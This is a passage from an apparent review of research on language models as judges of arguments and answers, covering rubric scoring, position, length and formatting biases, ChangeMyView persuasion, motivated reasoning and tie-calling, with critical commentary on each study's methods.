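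Examiners can't write a rule for everything in advance, especially when a question has several defensible answers. In Nagl's example, part A is worth four points and part B six, but B arises only if the answer to A is yes. A candidate who makes a good case for "no" never reaches B. Marking that answer out of ten penalizes a sound argument, but marking it out of four could give full marks for much less work, so the examiner has to decide what is fair. Nagl found no study testing whether automatic graders of legal answers handle such alternatives correctly.

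Rubrics can also miss overall quality. In JudgmentBench, a study that Nagl describes, practising attorneys judged legal answers generated at three levels of quality. Their rubric scores correlated with the intended order at only 0.15, compared with 0.91 for their direct comparisons. GPT-5.4's comparisons also matched the intended order better than its rubric scores did (0.38 against 0.20). The design favoured comparisons because the better answers were better in every respect, so an overall impression was enough to rank them. People who compare answers directly can still disagree, and the law graduates agreed on only 100 of 180 pairs.

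A rubric for arguments is most useful for the parts of cogency that someone can specify in advance, such as whether a premise is correct or a necessary step is missing. Markers will still have to judge for themselves how serious a flaw is and whether an unexpected line of reasoning is just as good, unless the rubric includes rules for these. Markers can also agree on style and overall quality, and the two raters of the German school essays agreed well on both. They had no answer key, but they had practised on the same essays and discussed their disagreements.

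## Consistent differences between models and people

Averaging a model's scores reduces its random errors but not a consistent bias, such as extra credit for long arguments.

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 models on MT-Bench, a standard set of 2,391 pairs of chatbot answers with human preferences. One model, Qwen 3 8B, repeated its verdicts almost perfectly (an alpha of 0.992). But when it saw the pairs in both orders, it favoured one position about 69% of the time, a bias that more runs would not have fixed. On 350 harder pairs with objectively correct answers, its agreement with those answers (kappa) was 0.289, while Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.875.

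Models are sometimes stricter than people and sometimes more lenient. Strong models judged GPT-2's debate speeches more strictly than people did, while GPT-4o was far more lenient than the examiners with the Polish legal judgments. Many studies of model bias don't measure what people prefer, so they can't show that a model's preference differs from people's.

### Length

Two 2026 studies seem to contradict each other about whether length affects models' judgments. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) found that some models prefer longer answers and one prefers shorter ones. Norman and colleagues found almost no effect of length in any of their 21 models.

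Soumik used 50 pairs of answers, each pair responding to the same question. The longer answer in each pair was supposed to add words to the shorter one but no new facts. The shorter answers averaged 64 words and the longer ones 178. A model's score is the share of pairs in which it preferred the longer answer minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one. Norman and colleagues instead used the natural pairs in MT-Bench and calculated the correlation between the difference in length and the model's verdict. The two studies have five models in common.

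| Model | Padded pairs, basic prompt | Padded pairs, detailed prompt | Correlation on natural pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.56 | 0.0011 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.32 | 0.0025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.36 | 0.0009 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.28 | 0.0031 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.14 | 0.0035 |

The evidence that Claude prefers shorter answers is weak. A score of −0.12 is a net difference of six pairs out of 50, which could easily be chance unless Claude called most of the other pairs ties. When Soumik used a more detailed prompt, which asked for step-by-step reasoning and scores on five criteria, all five models, including Claude, leaned towards the longer answer.

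Llama's and Gemini Pro's preferences are too large to be chance, but the pairs don't perfectly separate length from quality. In 16 of the 50, the version that was meant to be longer came out shorter than the original. Soumik scored these pairs by actual length, so the original counted as the longer answer, and it may also have been better.

Soumik also tested the models on 25 pairs in which one answer was a complete text of about 485 words and the other was the same text cut to about 182. The models chose the complete answer 88% to 100% of the time. This shows that Claude and GPT-4o don't avoid long answers in general. It reveals little about Llama and Gemini, because a model that always chose the longer answer would have got every pair right.

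The two studies' results differ partly because one used natural pairs of answers and the other used pairs built to be equally good. A mild preference for length has less effect on natural pairs, because it won't change the verdict when one answer is clearly better. But this can't explain correlations as low as 0.001. People judged 24% of the MT-Bench pairs in Soumik's sample to be ties. If Llama preferred the longer answer in those pairs as strongly as in the padded ones, and length made no difference in the rest, the correlation would be roughly 0.1.

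The correlations are suspiciously small. With 2,391 pairs, chance alone would typically move a correlation about 0.02 away from zero, but the largest of the 21 is 0.0103. Even an unbiased model should show some correlation, since better answers are often longer. A scoring error could explain this. Norman and colleagues showed each pair in both orders, and if they reversed the answers without also reversing the length difference, any preference for length would cancel out. This is a guess, but anyone could check it against the individual judgments, which they plan to release. They also warn against generalizing from one prompt and one measure of length. For now, the padded pairs are better evidence, at least for Llama and Gemini.

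Neither study measured how much people prefer longer answers. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) provides a human comparison, but for arguments instead of chatbot answers. It uses data from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. Posters who change their minds mark the reply that persuaded them. The researchers matched 3,016 successful replies with unsuccessful replies to the same posts, then asked eight models to take the role of the poster and say whether each reply had changed their view.

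Longer replies were more likely to succeed with both people and models. The odds ratio for length was 1.46 for people and 1.36 for models, where a value above 1 favours longer replies. A model that favours long arguments may therefore be no different from people in this respect. However, these were natural replies, and the longer ones probably contained more substance. To find out whether padding sways models more than people, researchers would need to test padded arguments on both.

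### Formatting and evidence

The largest bias Soumik found was toward markdown, a simple markup for headings, bullet points and bold text. When two answers had the same content, Gemini 2.5 Pro's preference for the formatted one scored +0.76, on the same kind of scale as for length. Claude Sonnet 4 scored +0.68, Llama +0.40 and GPT-4o +0.10. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered Claude's score to +0.49 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's to +0.60.

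Here Soumik did collect human judgments, but from only two people, including Soumik. They chose the formatted answer 57% of the time on 30 pairs, compared with 73% to 97% for every model except GPT-4o. They agreed with each other on only 53% of the pairs, so they had no clear shared preference. The gap between these two readers and the most biased models is large, but two readers are too few to show what people in general prefer. The models' preference also varied by subject. Claude always preferred formatting in answers about mathematics but had no net preference in creative writing, so Claude may partly be responding to readability.

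On ChangeMyView, formatting mattered about equally to people and models. The table gives odds ratios from Chen and colleagues, with the eight models pooled.

| Feature | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Longer reply | 1.46 | 1.36 |
| Links in the reply | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| Bullet points or numbered lists in the reply | 1.06 | 1.05 |
| Reply shares fewer words with the post | 1.15 | 0.91 |
| More "we" and "our" in the reply | 1.03 | 0.90 |
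| More words like "certainly" in the reply | 1.07 | 1.01 |
| Longer original post | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| More "I" and "my" in the original post | 0.99 | 1.16 |

Chen and colleagues report almost identical estimates of how much models and people favour formatting. They conclude that models favour it more, because only the models' effect was statistically significant. But the models' estimate is based on eight times as many judgments, which makes it easier for a small effect to reach significance.

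The fourth row shows a more convincing difference. Replies that brought in new vocabulary did better with people and worse with models. Posters have usually thought about the points in their own post, so a reply that repeats them is less likely to change their minds. The models may have treated overlap with the post as a sign that the reply was relevant.

Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, found something similar in earlier models, including Llama 2, GPT-4 and Claude Instant. They collected web pages that gave opposite answers to questions such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They showed a model one passage for "yes" and one for "no", asked it the question, and counted how often its answer matched each passage. Then they edited passages and measured how those counts changed.

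Adding scientific references to a passage or rewriting it in a neutral tone either had no effect or made it less persuasive to models. Adding an opening line stating that the text was about the question made it more persuasive, although the line provided no new evidence. Wan and colleagues conclude that models rely too much on relevance and ignore features that matter to people.

Wan and colleagues compared models with people only indirectly, using older research into how people judge the credibility of websites. They didn't show people the edited passages. The models were also answering a question, not rating the passages. When Wan and colleagues asked models directly how convincing a passage was, the ratings had little to do with which passages the models' answers had agreed with.

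The ChangeMyView results support their conclusion about staying on topic better than their conclusion about references. The newer models again favoured text that stayed close to the topic, but links, the nearest thing to references in that study, helped almost as much with models as with people. The two studies differ in too many ways to show whether models have changed since 2024.

### Changing one's mind

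Whether an argument changes someone's mind depends on more than its quality. Suppose three people put the odds that a claim is true at 9 to 1, 2 to 1 and even. All three read the same argument against it and agree that it should divide their odds by three. The first then thinks the claim is 75% likely to be true, the second 40% and the third 25%. They rate the argument identically, but only the second switches from believing the claim to doubting it. An excellent argument can also fail to change a reader's mind because the reader has heard it before.

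On ChangeMyView, both people and models were also less likely to change their view when the original post was long, even though the post's length has nothing to do with how good the reply was.

Models were poor at predicting which replies had succeeded. Their kappas with the posters' decisions ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5. Since exactly half of the replies had succeeded, these kappas mean the models were right 54% to 59% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

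Chen and colleagues sort the models into three groups by their errors. Three models were resistant, meaning they rejected replies that had worked more often than they accepted replies that hadn't. Four were receptive, and one, MiniMax-M2.5, was neutral. Their figures imply that GLM-4.7 reported a change of mind for 33% of replies and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite for 80%.

These labels depend heavily on the prompt. When the researchers asked the models to predict the poster's reaction as an outside observer, all eight became resistant. Gemini's share of positive answers fell from 80% to 20%, while its accuracy hardly changed (54% and 53%). The researchers suggest that a model playing the poster tends to give in to whoever is arguing with it. The models' caution as observers may be reasonable, because most replies on the forum presumably fail. Successful replies make up half of this dataset only because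 the researchers paired each one with a failure.

The low kappas don't show that models are worse than people at this task, because nobody asked other people to predict the posters' decisions. Strangers might not do much better than the models. In Rescala and colleagues' study of online debates, crowd workers were no better than GPT-4 at predicting which side a particular voter would agree with. The posters' decisions are also noisy, since some of the replies that count as failures did persuade the poster later in the conversation.

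The models agreed with each other more than with the posters, with kappas between models ranging from 0.19 to 0.55. If their errors had been independent, these kappas would have been below 0.05. The models therefore tended to misjudge the same replies, so averaging their judgments would leave much of the error in place. They may share a bias that people don't have, or most human readers might make the same wrong predictions, for example when a reply is good but the poster has heard it before. Asking several people to judge the same replies would distinguish between these explanations.

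Chen and colleagues also report that models undervalue emotional appeals. Replies that relied only on these appeals persuaded 42% of posters and, on average, 24% of models. But there were only about 60 such replies, and another model, GPT-5.1, had picked them out.

### Argument strength and party cues

Party loyalty can bias people's ratings of argument quality, and models might have learned the same bias from human text. Pate, He and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, repeated four American experiments on motivated reasoning, or reasoning towards a conclusion one wants to reach. They gave ten models, most of them small, the original texts and questions. Two of the experiments included ratings of argument strength.

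In one study, published in 2013 by James Druckman and colleagues, people read arguments for and against oil drilling or the DREAM Act, a proposal to give some young immigrants legal status. The arguments on each side were either strong or weak, and some people also learned where the parties stood. For each version, Pate and colleagues subtracted the average rating of the opposing argument from that of the supporting one. They then compared how this difference varied across versions for models and for people. Agreement, measured by Kendall's tau, ranged from 0.23 to 0.52 for the seven models that gave enough answers.

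That is moderate agreement, but most of the models did not reliably rate strong arguments above weak ones. Only o3-mini and Mistral Small 4 broadly did so on drilling, and only Gemini 2.0 Flash did on the DREAM Act. This looks like a real weakness, although the "strong" and "weak" labels came from the original experiment and are not an objective standard.

In the other experiment, published by Kevin Mullinix in 2016, no model's ratings correlated significantly with people's. Pate and colleagues treat this as further evidence that models can't assess arguments as people do. But everyone who read about a given proposal saw the same arguments. Only the surrounding information changed, such as which party supported the proposal and how divided the parties were. A rater who judged only the arguments would give them the same scores every time, so a low correlation with people could be a good sign.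 Most of the models weren't this consistent, though. Their ratings also varied between versions, but not in the way people's did.

The human comparison has a similar problem. Where the original results were split by party, Pate and colleagues compared the models only with Democrats, reasoning that most models lean left. This would penalize a model unaffected by party for not reacting like a Democrat.

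They also found that models' opinions on a policy matched their ratings of the arguments less closely than people's did, which they interpret as inconsistency in the models. In Mullinix's experiment, tau was 0.90 for people and 0.19 to 0.66 for models. But people would also show a very close match if their opinions influenced how they rated the arguments, as in Taber and Lodge's experiments. The models' lower tau is a fault only if opinions are supposed to follow from these arguments alone.

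Missing answers limit all these comparisons. Only three models answered often enough to be included in all four experiments, and Claude 4.5 Haiku was left out of every one. The wording often affected whether a model answered, so the remaining answers may not be typical.

### Picking a winner when people are divided

Models also call fewer ties than people do. In Soumik's sample of 400 MT-Bench pairs, people called 24% ties, while four of the five models called 3% or 4%. Claude Sonnet 4 matched the human rate with a basic prompt but dropped to 4% when told to reason step by step. On the Webis arguments, Llama 3.3 also called fewer ties than people did.

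Norman and colleagues found that their models agreed with people on 79% to 85% of the MT-Bench pairs, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.38 to 0.51. Ties explain much of this gap, which the researchers attribute to chance agreement. The percentages leave out pairs that people called ties, while kappa seems to include them. On the pairs with a human winner, 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.70. The models were fairly good at picking the winner when people chose one, but poor at recognizing the pairs that people called ties.

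Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025), in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, tested this on about 900 divisive questions, covering moral dilemmas, matters of taste, unsolved scientific problems and political controversies. Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, first answered each question, with "debatable" or "neutral" as an option. Then each model wrote a short answer for each side, and another copy of it judged the two answers by scoring them separately from 0 to 10 or by comparing them.

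The models were generally most neutral when answering for themselves and least neutral when comparing two answers, even though they could call a tie. When they scored the two answers separately, they gave both the same score less often than they gave neutral answers of their own on controversial questions and matters of taste, but more often on ambiguous questions about language.

Radharapu and colleagues conclude that models take sides on these topics when they act as judges, but their evidence doesn't establish this, because a judge can think a question is open and still find one answer better argued. They also noticed that the models focused more on reasoning and presentation than on the position itself. Showing that a model favours a position would require rewriting the answers several times and checking whether the same side kept winning.

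The researchers also let different models argue the two sides in a debate. The share of ties depended mainly on which model judged, not on which models debated. They take this as a sign that judges stick to their initial stance. But a model could call the same number of ties each time and still choose different winners, so this result can't show that it has a fixed opinion.

In a comparison covering some of the questions, the more decisive models matched the division among people less well. This is partly a result of the design, because a model's distribution came from repeated runs, while the human one came from many different people. One person answering the same question three times wouldn't reproduce the division among many people either.

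It is still unclear whether models rate arguments for one political side higher when the quality is equal. The models could have had difficulty with the DREAM Act arguments because of a political preference, or because they can't tell strong arguments from weak ones. The mirrored arguments that Deans-Browne and Singmann used with people would test this better, because the left-wing and right-wing versions contain essentially the same sentences. If a model consistently rated one side's version higher across many topics and prompts, it would be responding to the conclusion rather than the reasoning.
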